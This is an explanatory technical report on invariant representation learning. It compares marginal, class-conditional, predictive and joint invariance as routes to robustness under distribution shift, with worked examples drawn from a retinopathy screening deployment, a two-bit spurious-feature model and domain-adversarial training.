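# Marginal, class-conditional, predictive and joint invariance: which one makes learned representations robust to unknown deployment data

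## Environments, representations and four meanings of invariance

Invariant representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for building models that still predict well when their data change. An ordinary model predicts well on new examples from the source it was trained on, but it can do much worse on examples from another source, such as a hospital with older cameras. When the training data come from several sources, a learning algorithm can find patterns that all of them share and base its predictions on those patterns alone, in the hope that they will also hold in a new source.

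Researchers have proposed at least four statistical definitions of "shared", and they are not equivalent. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, observed that the resulting methods "generally contradict each other". Explaining these contradictions takes some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from a real case.

### A screening model in eleven clinics

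Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. According to the April 2020 MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million diabetic patients, who could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read a photograph of the retina. Google had a neural network that could detect the disease from the same photograph in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory.

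Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the model in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them about it. Lighting varied between clinics and affected the photographs, and the system classed some images with blurs or dark areas as "ungradable" (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The system rejected more than a fifth of images, according to the MIT Technology Review article. Wang and Veitch, who use the clinics as a worked example, list worn cameras and inconsistent use of the eye drops that widen the pupil as further differences between clinics.

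The clinics complained mostly about cases the system did not grade, and the model did well in a trial of its accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate on vision-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who read the same images. Google has since counted more than 600,000 screenings. Every part of the general problem is visible in this case.

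X is the input, here the photograph, and Y is the label, here whether the patient has the disease. An *environment*, which many papers call a "domain", is one source of data, here a clinic, with its own joint distribution Pₑ(X, Y). The variable E records which environment an example comes from. A *representation* φ is a function that turns the input into features φ(X), which in a neural network are usually the outputs of one of the last layers. A good φ for screening would keep the state of the blood vessels and drop the brightness of the room. A simpler function w, the classifier, turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is f(X) = w(φ(X)).

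A loss function scores each prediction against the true label, and the *risk* Rₑ(f) is the average loss of f in environment e. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The default way to train is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means choosing the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, regardless of which environment each example came from.

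Arjovsky (2019) points out in the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that ERM is essentially the best available method for someone who expects future environments to come from the same pool as the training ones, cares about average performance, and knows nothing else about the problem. These are substantial conditions. A new clinic with a different camera may violate the first, and a health ministry responsible for every clinic will probably not accept average performance as the goal.

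### What the learner sees, and what counts as success

Suppose Google wants to install the model in a twelfth clinic. In *domain adaptation*, the developers already have photographs from that clinic, usually without diagnoses, and can adjust the model to them. In *domain generalisation*, they have no data from it. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) makes the same distinction. An adaptation method can compare training photographs with deployment photographs directly. A generalisation method can only compare the training clinics with one another and has to assume that what they have in common extends to the twelfth. Nguyen, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations*, put the word "hope" in quotation marks when they describe this step, rightly, because an invariance that holds in training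 may not hold in deployment. This report is about unknown deployment data, so the setting from here on is domain generalisation.

"Robust" can also mean two things: *equal risk*, where Rₑ(f) is the same in every environment, or low *worst-case risk*, where the largest Rₑ(f) over a stated set of possible environments is small. Neither implies the other. A predictor that tosses a coin has equal risk, but its error rate is 50% in every clinic. A predictor that errs on 5% of patients in bright clinics and 12% in dim ones has unequal risk, but its worst-case risk is lower than that of a predictor that errs on 15% everywhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows with a simple counterexample that even features with a perfectly stable relation to the label do not guarantee equal risk.

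Arjovsky uses worst-case risk as the main measure and acknowledges its defects. One very hard environment can determine the maximum, so two predictors that perform equally there get the same score even if one is far better everywhere else. Averaging over environments would avoid this, but it requires a probability for each possible environment, which people rarely have. The worst case also depends on the stated set of environments. If the set includes clinics where the disease looks nothing like it does in training, no method will achieve a low worst-case risk, so some assumption about how environments can differ is unavoidable.

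### How environments can differ

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X given Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X)

The common types of shift are claims about which of these factors change.

Under *label shift*, the class frequencies P(Y) differ between environments while P(X given Y) stays the same. For example, one clinic may serve an older population with more retinopathy than another, while diseased retinas look the same in photographs from both. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) differs while P(Y given X) stays the same. If the label is the grade a specialist assigns from the photograph, clinics may send in different mixtures of photographs while the grading rule stays the same. P(X given Y) can also change. For example, a dim room alters how a diseased eye looks to the camera, whether or not the disease is more common there.

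In the Thai trial, the model flagged 91.4% of the patients with vision-threatening disease and cleared 95.4% of those without it. Label shift implies that these two rates stay fixed while the frequency of the disease changes. With the same model, about 83% of flagged patients have the disease in a clinic where 20% of all patients do, but only about 51% in a clinic where 5% do. When class frequencies change, P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) generally cannot both stay the same.

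Real deployments tend to combine these changes. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, complain that most work on domain generalisation lets P(X given Y) vary and assumes that P(Y) does not. They prove a bound that keeps the two apart. For a bounded loss that varies smoothly with the features,

new risk ≤ pooled risk + Σ |π′(c) − π(c)| · R(c) + L · Σ π′(c) · W₁(P′(c), P(c))

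where both sums run over the classes c. Here π(c) is the frequency of class c in the pooled training environments, R(c) is the predictor's risk on that class, and P(c) is the distribution of its features. The primed symbols are the same quantities in the new environment. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. L is a constant for how sharply the loss reacts to a change in features.

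The first sum depends on how class frequencies differ between the new environment and the pool. Each difference is multiplied by the risk on that class, so the sum shrinks when the predictor does well on every class. The second sum depends on how the distribution of features within each class differs between the new environment and the pool. It is zero when the representation makes these distributions match, but the first sum can still be large.

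### The four invariances

In the table, P₁ and P₂ are the distributions in any two environments, and the sign ⟂ means "is statistically independent of".

| Invariance | In words | As an equality | As an independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The features have the same distribution in every environment | P₁(φ(X)) = P₂(φ(X)) | φ(X) ⟂ E |
| Class-conditional | Within each class, the features have the same distribution in every environment | P₁(φ(X) given Y) = P₂(φ(X) given Y) | φ(X) ⟂ E given Y |
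| Predictive | The label has the same distribution given the features in every environment | P₁(Y given φ(X)) = P₂(Y given φ(X)) | Y ⟂ E given φ(X) |
| Joint | Features and label together have the same distribution in every environment | P₁(φ(X), Y) = P₂(φ(X), Y) | (φ(X), Y) ⟂ E |

For the clinics, marginal invariance means that you could not tell which clinic a large batch of patients came from by looking only at their features. Class-conditional invariance means that you could not tell from the features of a batch in which every patient has the disease, or of one in which every patient is healthy. Predictive invariance means that patients with the same features have the same probability of disease at every clinic. Joint invariance means that you could not tell which clinic a batch came from by looking at each patient's features and diagnosis together.

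Published terminology is inconsistent, especially in its use of "conditional". Wang and Veitch use "conditional distribution invariance" for invariance of P(φ(X) given Y). Nguyen and colleagues use "conditional distribution alignment" for alignment of P(Y given φ(X)), which Wang and Veitch call sufficiency. Two papers can therefore both recommend "conditional" invariance but condition in opposite directions. The names in the table never use "conditional" on its own.

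None of the four kinds of invariance is useful without accuracy. Consider a φ that ignores the photograph and outputs zero for every patient. Its distribution is the same in every clinic, overall and within each class, so it always satisfies marginal and class-conditional invariance. A constant carries no information about the patient, so P(Y given φ(X)) equals P(Y), and φ satisfies predictive invariance exactly when the class frequencies are equal across environments. The same condition applies to joint invariance. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that a regression on no features can satisfy predictive invariance, the kind they prefer, and still predict badly.

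Every method therefore has two objectives. In the ideal version it looks for the predictor with the lowest training risk among those whose representation satisfies the chosen invariance. In practice most methods minimise a sum,

average training risk + λ · (penalty for violating the invariance)

where the number λ sets how much accuracy the learner will give up for how much invariance. At λ = 0 this is ERM. With a very large λ, a constant φ can become the best solution whenever it satisfies the invariance and no informative φ does.

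Choosing which invariance to enforce is a separate problem from enforcing it. Wang and Veitch argue that the right choice depends on the causal structure of the data, and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) starts from the same premise.

### Two bits

Kamath and colleagues devised a much smaller example than the clinics, in which everything can be calculated. It is an abstract version of an image experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. The label Y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The input is two bits, each also +1 or −1. The *shape* bit agrees with Y with probability 0.75 in every environment. The *colour* bit agrees with Y with probability 0.9 in one training environment, 0.8 in another, and 0.1 in deployment. Given Y, the two bits are independent.

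Colour is a *spurious feature*, meaning that its association with the label in training can change elsewhere, and here it reverses. From the training data alone, colour still looks better than shape, because it matches the label more often in both training environments.

ERM pools the two training environments, so colour agrees with Y 85% of the time. Suppose the shape bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1. Either Y is +1 and colour is wrong, which has weight 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, or Y is −1 and shape is wrong, which has weight 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. The probability that Y is +1 is then 0.1125 / 0.325, or about 35%, so the best guess is −1, the colour bit. By symmetry, the best guess also matches colour when the signs are swapped, so the ERM predictor always predicts the colour bit.

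| Environment | Accuracy of the ERM predictor | Accuracy of shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Training 2 | 80% | 75% |
| Deployment | 10% | 75% |

The shape predictor is robust in both senses. Its error rate is 25% in every environment, however colour behaves, so its risk is equal across environments and its worst-case error is also 25%. The ERM predictor's error rate rises towards 100% as colour's agreement with the label falls towards zero.

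The image experiment gave a similar result. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green with the probabilities above and trained a small neural network to tell low digits from high ones, after flipping a quarter of the labels at random. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in deployment. Colour alone allows only 85% in training, so the network had presumably memorised some images as well. A similar network given the digits in grey reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in deployment, close to the 75% ceiling for a model that ignores colour.

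The two bits also show how much accuracy domain generalisation loses compared with adaptation. Shape and colour agree 70% of the time in the first training environment and 65% in the second, but only 30% of the time in deployment. A learner could detect this drop from unlabelled deployment data. If it also knew that shape is still right 75% of the time and that the bits still err independently, it could work out that colour is now wrong 90% of the time, answer with the opposite of colour, and be right 90% of the time. Without deployment data a learner cannot do this, so the steady 75% from shape is the sensible target.

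Kamath and colleagues keep the two classes equally common, which hides the differences between the four invariances because the shape bit then satisfies all of them. Suppose instead that class frequencies differ, as they would between clinics, and Y is +1 half the time in one environment and 80% of the time in another. The shape bit behaves the same within each class, so class-conditional invariance still holds. But shape now equals +1 in 50% of examples in the first environment and 65% in the second, which breaks marginal invariance. When shape is +1, the probability that Y is +1 is 75% in the first environment and about 92% in the second, which breaks predictive invariance and therefore joint invariance. A method that strictly enforced any of these three would have to discard the shape bit, the one feature that works.

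## Marginal invariance: the same feature distribution in every environment

Marginal invariance is the only one of the four whose definition does not involve labels, so developers can check it on photographs from a new clinic before a specialist has graded them.

Most of the theory comes from domain adaptation, with one labelled *source* environment S and one unlabelled *target* environment T. Domain generalisation methods apply much the same mathematics to the training environments alone.

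### The bound behind the idea

The usual justification is a theorem that the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed in papers of 2006 and 2010. In the form that Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, use, it holds for every classifier h in a chosen family:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ*

Take any two classifiers in the family and measure how often they disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The divergence d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces. λ* is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in the family can achieve. (It has nothing to do with the penalty weight λ.)

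To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. On T, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on T. Their disagreement rate on T is at most d higher than on S. On S, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

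A developer can measure the source error and estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but needs target labels to measure λ*. Developers commonly assume that λ* is small and reduce the other two terms. If h takes features φ(X) as input instead of raw inputs, d is zero when φ(X) has the same distribution in both environments.

### Kernel matching

In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) wanted to classify blood cells. An instrument measures each cell's chemical attributes, and an expert then sorts the cells into types by hand, which is slow. Each patient is an environment, and the classifier should work on a new patient without retraining.

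Their method, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Averaging the kernel over one patient's cells turns that patient's distribution into a single point in an abstract space. With a suitable kernel, two patients have the same point only if their distributions are identical. DICA measures how far the points spread around their mean, then finds a low-dimensional projection of the data that makes the spread small while keeping the information about the label. The calculation reduces to a standard eigenvalue problem. *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (2019) credits DICA with bringing the shared subspace idea into domain generalisation.

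Muandet and colleagues assume that P(Y given X) is stable or varies smoothly with P(X). This is reasonable for cells, since a cell's type depends on its chemistry in every patient. The assumption would fail if the input were only the colour bit from the two-bit example, because colour is +1 half the time in every environment but its relation to the label reverses.

### Domain-adversarial training

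*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) measures the mismatch with a second classifier instead of a kernel. The network consists of the representation φ, the label classifier w, and a *domain classifier* c that predicts from the features whether an image came from S or from T. If c can do no better than chance, the features probably have similar distributions.

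In the image experiments, one training step goes as follows.

1. The algorithm draws 128 images, half from S with their labels and half from T without labels.
2. φ computes features for all 128 images. From these, w predicts labels for the source half, and c predicts the environment of every image.
3. The algorithm computes a label loss on the source half and a domain loss on all the images.
4. It adjusts w to lower the label loss, and c to lower the domain loss.
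5. It adjusts φ to lower the label loss and to *raise* the domain loss.

In symbols, φ and w minimise

label loss − λ · domain loss

while c minimises the domain loss. The training is "adversarial" because φ and c move the domain loss in opposite directions.

The last step needs a workaround, because standard training software lowers every loss it receives and would adjust φ to make the environments easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues put a "gradient reversal layer" between φ and c. This layer passes the features on unchanged in the forward direction. In the backward direction, where the software computes how each parameter should change, it multiplies the gradient by −1. They also raise λ gradually from 0 to 1, since the output of c is mostly noise at the start.

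The error rate of the domain classifier c can be used to estimate a divergence closely related to the one in the Ben-David bound. If c is wrong on a fraction ε of images, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 2 when c is always right and 0 when it is right half the time. The bound's theoretical guarantee holds only if the family of domain classifiers contains the family of label classifiers. If c is too simple or undertrained, it can fail to separate environments that differ greatly.

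The method can work well. Ganin and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a plain background, and tested on MNIST digits blended into colour photographs. The network got 52% right without adaptation and 77% with adversarial training, while a network trained on target labels got 96%. But when the test images were photographs of house numbers, adversarial training did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of about 25%.

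### Perfect matching with every answer wrong

A constant φ matches the feature distributions perfectly but predicts badly, which shows up as high source error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a φ that also matches perfectly and allows zero source error, but fails completely on the target.

The input is a single number x. In the source, x is uniform on (−1, 0), and the label is 1 when x is above −1/2. In the target, x is uniform on (1, 2), and the label is 1 when x is below 3/2. Answering 1 when x lies between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, is always correct in both the source and the target. So λ* is zero, and the problem is easy before any matching.

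Now let φ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform on (0, 1), so the match is exact. The labels, however, are now the wrong way round:

| Feature value | Source input | Source label | Target input | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |

The source and target labels are opposites at every feature value. Any prediction a classifier makes from the features is therefore right in one environment and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors always sum to 1. The classifier with no source error predicts 1 for feature values above 1/2, and it is wrong on every target example.

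This is consistent with the Ben-David bound. On the raw input λ* was 0, but on the features the best joint error is 1, so the bound on the target error is 0 + 0 + 1, which is uninformative. Common practice is to treat λ* as a small constant, but it depends on φ, so changing φ to reduce d can raise λ* by more than d falls. Without target labels, a developer cannot detect this.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ* with the average difference between the source's and the target's labelling rules. Under covariate shift this difference is zero, so matched feature distributions and a small source error are enough. But covariate shift has to hold for the *features*. In the example, a single rule labels the raw inputs of both environments correctly. No single rule does this for the features, because φ sends −0.25 and 1.75, which have different labels, to the same value.

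### When class frequencies differ

The two classes are equally common in both of those environments. When class frequencies differ, exact matching guarantees some error, whichever φ achieves it.

Zhao and colleagues state the result using the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, written d_JS. To compute it, average the two distributions, measure how far each one is from that average with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another), take the mean of the two measurements, and take the square root. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1. Let Y_S and Y_T be the labels in the two environments and Z_S and Z_T the features. Whenever the labels are at least as far apart as the features,

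source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the distributions of predictions in the two environments are at most as far apart as the distributions of features. In each environment, the distance between the distributions of predictions and true labels is at most the square root of the error rate. Therefore, if the label distributions are further apart than the feature distributions, the square roots of the two error rates must add up to at least the difference.

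Suppose the feature distributions in S and T match exactly, and that half the patients in S have the disease while 90% of those in T do. The classifier then flags the same fraction q of patients in both places. If the true fraction with the disease is p, the classifier must be wrong on at least a fraction |q − p| of all patients. Its errors on S and T therefore sum to at least |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9|, which is never below 0.4. A classifier that is perfect on S flags exactly half the patients, so its error on T is at least 40%.

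For the same frequencies, the Jensen–Shannon version gives a lower bound of only about 0.07. It also covers imperfect matching, but the arithmetic extends to that case too. If the flagged fractions can differ by up to t, the errors sum to at least 0.4 − t. Neither version explains the errors in the previous example, which sum to 1 even though the classes are balanced and both lower bounds are zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight.

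The arithmetic applies to any two environments. If 5% of patients have retinopathy in one training clinic and 20% in another, any classifier on perfectly matched features has error rates that sum to at least 15 percentage points across the two. In domain generalisation, this error comes from differences in disease rate among the training clinics. An unseen twelfth clinic with an unusual disease rate does not add to it, because training does not match that clinic's features to the others.

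Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in three sets of digit images, MNIST, USPS and the house numbers, whose class frequencies differ. They ran adversarial training on four source–target pairs. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. The effect was stronger after they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST source.

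The declining curves may reflect ordinary overfitting to the source. On photographs of office objects, Ganin and colleagues also saw target accuracy fall late in training, and it fell much more when they switched the domain classifier off. The experiments with artificially unbalanced classes are more persuasive evidence, because the decline grew when the researchers changed the class frequencies.

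### Overlap and lost information

Johansson and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, but they concentrate on two other problems with matching.

Exact matching is often stricter than it needs to be. The *support* of a distribution is the set of values that can occur under it. Suppose that the source clinic treats patients of all ages and the target clinic treats only the elderly. The two feature distributions differ, but the source data include plenty of elderly patients, so a classifier with enough source data should do well on the target without any matching. Adaptation here needs the source support to cover the target support. Equal distributions guarantee this coverage but are not necessary for it.

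To test this, Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as the source and MNIST with some digit classes removed as the target. Everything in the target also occurs in the source, so training on the source alone should be hard to improve on. Adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more classes. When the target was digits over colour photographs, adversarial training helped while the class frequencies were similar, but it was no better than training on the source alone once they had removed enough classes.

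They then kept the features fixed and refitted only the final classifier, using target labels. Accuracy recovered almost to that of a network trained fully on the target. So the features still separated the target's digits, but the classifier fitted to source labels assigned them to the wrong classes.

The other problem is information loss. A φ that is not invertible merges different inputs into one feature value. The label distribution at that value is an average over the merged inputs, which the two environments may weight differently, so covariate shift can hold for X and fail for φ(X). Johansson and colleagues prove a bound on the target error with three parts: a reweighted source error, a penalty for target features that the source barely covers, and a term for information that φ loses unequally in the two environments. The last term is zero when φ is invertible, but an invertible φ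 cannot improve the overlap. Like λ*, this term cannot be observed without target labels. Johansson and colleagues suggest training φ so that a decoder can approximately reconstruct the input from the features, which limits the information loss but does not rule it out.

In their simplest example, a perfect invariant representation exists, but no algorithm can identify it without a further assumption. Inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 when the vertical coordinate is positive. Source points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points in the upper-right and lower-left. Each coordinate on its own is uniform in both environments and allows perfect source accuracy. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is also perfect on the target, but one that uses the horizontal coordinate is wrong on every target point. The labelled source data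 and unlabelled target data give no reason to prefer either coordinate.

In *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) show that the target risk exactly equals the source risk, plus a term for how much the label distribution given the features differs between environments, plus a term for how much the feature distribution differs. Adversarial training acts on the feature distributions and does not target the label term.

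### The colour bit passes the test

The two-bit example, here with balanced classes again, has a second training environment, which might be expected to help.

A φ that keeps both bits fails the marginal test, because the bits agree more often in the first training environment than in the second. To pass exactly, φ must merge the four possible inputs into groups that each have the same probability in both environments. The two inputs where the bits agree each have probability 35% in the first environment and 32.5% in the second, and the two where they disagree each have 15% and 17.5%. A group's probability therefore stays the same only if it contains as many agreeing inputs as disagreeing ones. Pairing one of each gives either the shape bit or the colour bit, and the only other option is to merge all four inputs.

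| Representation | Passes the marginal test | Best accuracy in training | Accuracy of that classifier in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | No | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone | Yes | 85% | 10% |
| Constant | Yes | 50% | 50% |

A method that picks the most accurate representation among those that satisfy marginal invariance will pick colour. It then makes the same predictions as ERM, so the invariance constraint has no effect. Unlabelled deployment data would not change the choice, because colour is +1 half the time there too.

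λ* again shows what went wrong. Treat the pooled training data as the source and deployment as the target. On the full input, the best joint error is 0.5, which shape achieves with 25% in each. On colour alone it is 0.95, from predicting the *opposite* of colour and being wrong 85% of the time in training and 10% in deployment.

The training data do contain evidence that colour is unreliable, because its agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80% between the two environments. A learner can detect this only by comparing features and labels together, and marginal matching doesn't use the labels.

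### Reweighting by class frequency

One response to the lower bound is to keep matching features but correct for class frequencies. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the bound of Zhao and colleagues to any number of classes. They then weight each source example by the frequency of its class in the target divided by its frequency in the source, and match the target features to the weighted source features.

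We can estimate the target class frequencies without target labels from the classifier's error rates on the source and its predictions on the target. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of each class in a balanced source and predicts class 1 for 82% of target examples. If p is the true frequency of class 1 in the target, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.82, so p = 0.9. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for class 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for class 0. The calculation is valid if the features have the same distribution within each class in both environments. This condition is class-conditional invariance, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues call *generalised label shift*.

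Their experiments are the best evidence that matching itself caused the earlier declines. On digit tasks where they had cut half of the source classes to 30% of their size, plain adversarial training reached 83.2% accuracy on the target. Weighting only the domain loss, with the true class frequencies, raised this to 94.4%, while weighting only the label loss raised it to 84.5%. Across 100 tasks with artificially varied class frequencies, the weighted method with estimated frequencies beat the plain one on every task, by 6.55 points on average, and the gain tended to grow with the difference in frequencies. These figures are the best target accuracy at any point in training, which can't be identified without target labels. Reporting the best accuracy favours the plain method, whose accuracy falls later in training, so the comparison if anything understates the gain from weighting.

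Reweighting does not help with the colour bit, however, because the classes are balanced in every environment. Every weight therefore equals 1, and the weighted test is the same as the unweighted one. This is also true of the example in which Zhao and colleagues' two errors sum to 1. Estimating the weights also requires unlabelled target data, which developers do not have when the deployment environment is unknown. They can still balance the classes across their labelled training environments, which removes the conflict between matching and accuracy there. Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave domain generalisation to future work.

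### Where marginal matching is the right condition

Matching works when every informative feature with a stable distribution also has a stable relation to the label. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why matching succeeds on digits blended into photographs. Changing the background alters every feature that depends on it, so the digit's shape is the main predictive signal with the same distribution in both environments. To match the distributions and still predict the label, φ must rely mainly on shape. They show the same effect in the example of the square by setting the horizontal coordinate to zero throughout the target. Its distribution then differs from the source, so only the vertical coordinate satisfies the matching condition.

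Matching feature distributions suits clinics that use different cameras but see similar mixes of patients. If the disease is also more common at some clinics than at others, matching will remove part of the disease signal along with the camera's effect. The feature distributions alone do not distinguish a change of camera from a change of patients, so telling them apart requires background knowledge. Wang and Veitch express that knowledge as assumptions about what causes what, and marginal invariance is the appropriate kind for one of their causal structures, called "confounded-outcome".

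## Class-conditional invariance: the same features within each class

Marginal matching fails when clinics differ in disease rate, because it compares all the patients at one clinic with all the patients at another. Class-conditional invariance compares diseased patients only with diseased patients, and healthy patients only with healthy ones, so disease rates can differ between clinics. It requires a label for every training example, which is available in domain generalisation.

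The class-conditional test also rejects the colour bit, which passed the marginal test. Among examples with Y = +1, colour is +1 90% of the time in the first training environment and 80% in the second, while shape is +1 75% of the time in both. Of all the ways to merge the four possible inputs, only shape alone and the constant representation pass, whatever the class frequencies are. With balanced classes, a method that picks the most accurate passing representation will pick shape, and its predictions will be right 75% of the time in deployment.

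### Matching one class at a time

The kernel method from the previous section turns each environment's feature distribution into a point and penalises the spread of the points. Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, use one point for each class in each environment. Let μₑ(y) be the point for class y in environment e, μ̄(y) the average of these points over the m training environments, and

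penalty = Σ over classes y of (1/m) · Σ over environments e of ‖μₑ(y) − μ̄(y)‖²

The penalty is zero when each class's feature distribution is the same in every domain. A constant φ also makes it zero, so the objective includes other terms that keep the classes apart.

Each point is an average over the examples of one class in one environment, and Li and colleagues warn that the penalty overfits easily when those examples are few. They therefore add a second penalty on the whole feature distribution of each environment, after weighting the classes equally so that differences in their frequency do not affect it. This penalty uses all the examples at once, but it can only supplement the first because it would not penalise the colour bit.

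The adversarial counterpart is CDANN, a 2018 method that adapts domain-adversarial training. In a common version, the domain classifier receives the label along with the features. If disease is more common at one clinic than another, the label alone helps predict the clinic, and φ cannot change that. φ is most effective against the domain classifier when the features add no information about the clinic beyond the label, which is class-conditional invariance.

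Both approaches split the data finely. Ten digit classes and five training environments make fifty groups, so a batch of 128 images has fewer than three per group on average. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) calls this splitting cumbersome when there are many classes or several nuisance attributes, and splitting does not work when the label is a continuous number. *DISCO* instead penalises a measure of statistical dependence between prediction and nuisance given the label, which needs no groups. Matching only the average features of each class takes less computation, and *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) does this for the upper of its two layers of features.

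Small groups may partly explain why CDANN does poorly on unbalanced data. Yeom and colleagues list results on five image datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples. CDANN scores below ERM on four of them, for example by 5 points on wildlife camera photographs (70.3% against 75.3%). The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since ordinary adversarial training also scores below ERM on the same four.

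### What a perfect match guarantees

Suppose that class-conditional invariance holds in the training clinics and also in the new one. Write R(y) for the *per-class risk*, the average loss among examples of class y. The classifier sees only φ(X), and within class y the distribution of φ(X) is the same everywhere, so R(y) is the same everywhere too. The risk in environment e is then

Rₑ = Σ over classes y of πₑ(y) · R(y)

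where πₑ(y) is the frequency of class y there. Only the weights change between environments. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when every example belongs to the worst class. The worst-case risk over all possible class frequencies is therefore the largest per-class risk.

The Thai screening model missed 8.6% of the patients with vision-threatening disease and wrongly flagged 4.6% of those without it. If those two rates hold elsewhere, the overall error rate is 4.8% in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, 5.4% where 20% do, and at most 8.6% in any clinic.

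A developer who does not know the new clinic's disease rate can lower this ceiling by moving the threshold at which the model flags a patient. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Somewhere between 4.6% and 8.6% the two rates meet, and at that point the worst case is as low as a change of threshold can make it, because any further move raises one of them. The risk is also then the same at every disease rate, so the predictor is robust in both of the senses from the first section. (A missed case is worse than a false alarm. A loss function can charge more for it, and the developer then equalises the average charges instead of the error rates.)

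In the two-bit example, the rule that answers with the shape bit is wrong on 25% of positives and 25% of negatives, so its accuracy is 75% whatever the class frequencies. Always answering "positive" is wrong on 0% of positives and 100% of negatives.

| Share of positives | Shape rule | Always "positive" | Best rule that uses shape and knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
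| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

At 90% positives, an example with a shape bit of −1 is still three times as likely to be positive as negative (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75), so the best rule ignores shape and always answers "positive". The shape rule is 15 points less accurate there, but it never falls below 75%, while "always positive" scores zero in an environment with no positives.

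The loss is smaller when the features are more informative. Li and colleagues concede that their method does not keep P(Y given φ(X)) fixed when class frequencies change, but argue that this matters little if the features are strongly related to the label. The example in the first section supports their argument. Increasing positives from 50% to 80% raised the probability that a shape bit of +1 means "positive" from 75% to 92%. If shape agreed with the label 99% of the time, the same increase would raise that probability only from 99% to 99.7%.

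### Generalised label shift

A developer who can collect unlabelled data from the new environment can recover the lost accuracy by estimating the class frequencies as in the previous section. If the shape bit is +1 in 70% of the new examples, the share of positives is p = (0.7 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.9, and the developer should switch to "always positive".

The calculation relies on generalised label shift, the assumption of Tachet des Combes and colleagues that the features have the same distribution within each class in the source and the target. This is much weaker than label shift, which requires the same of the raw inputs. It also allows perfect prediction. If the label is a fixed function of the input, using that function as the features satisfies the assumption at any class frequencies.

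With more than two classes, the calculation becomes a system of linear equations. Let C be the table of how often the classifier predicts class i on source examples of class j, as a share of all source examples, and μ the list of how often it predicts each class on the target. Under generalised label shift,

μ = C · w

where w lists the class weights from the previous section. Solving this directly is numerically unstable, so they search for the non-negative weights that fit best. A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise. In the two-bit case the solution divides by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so an error of 2 points in the count of shape bits becomes an error of 4 points in p.

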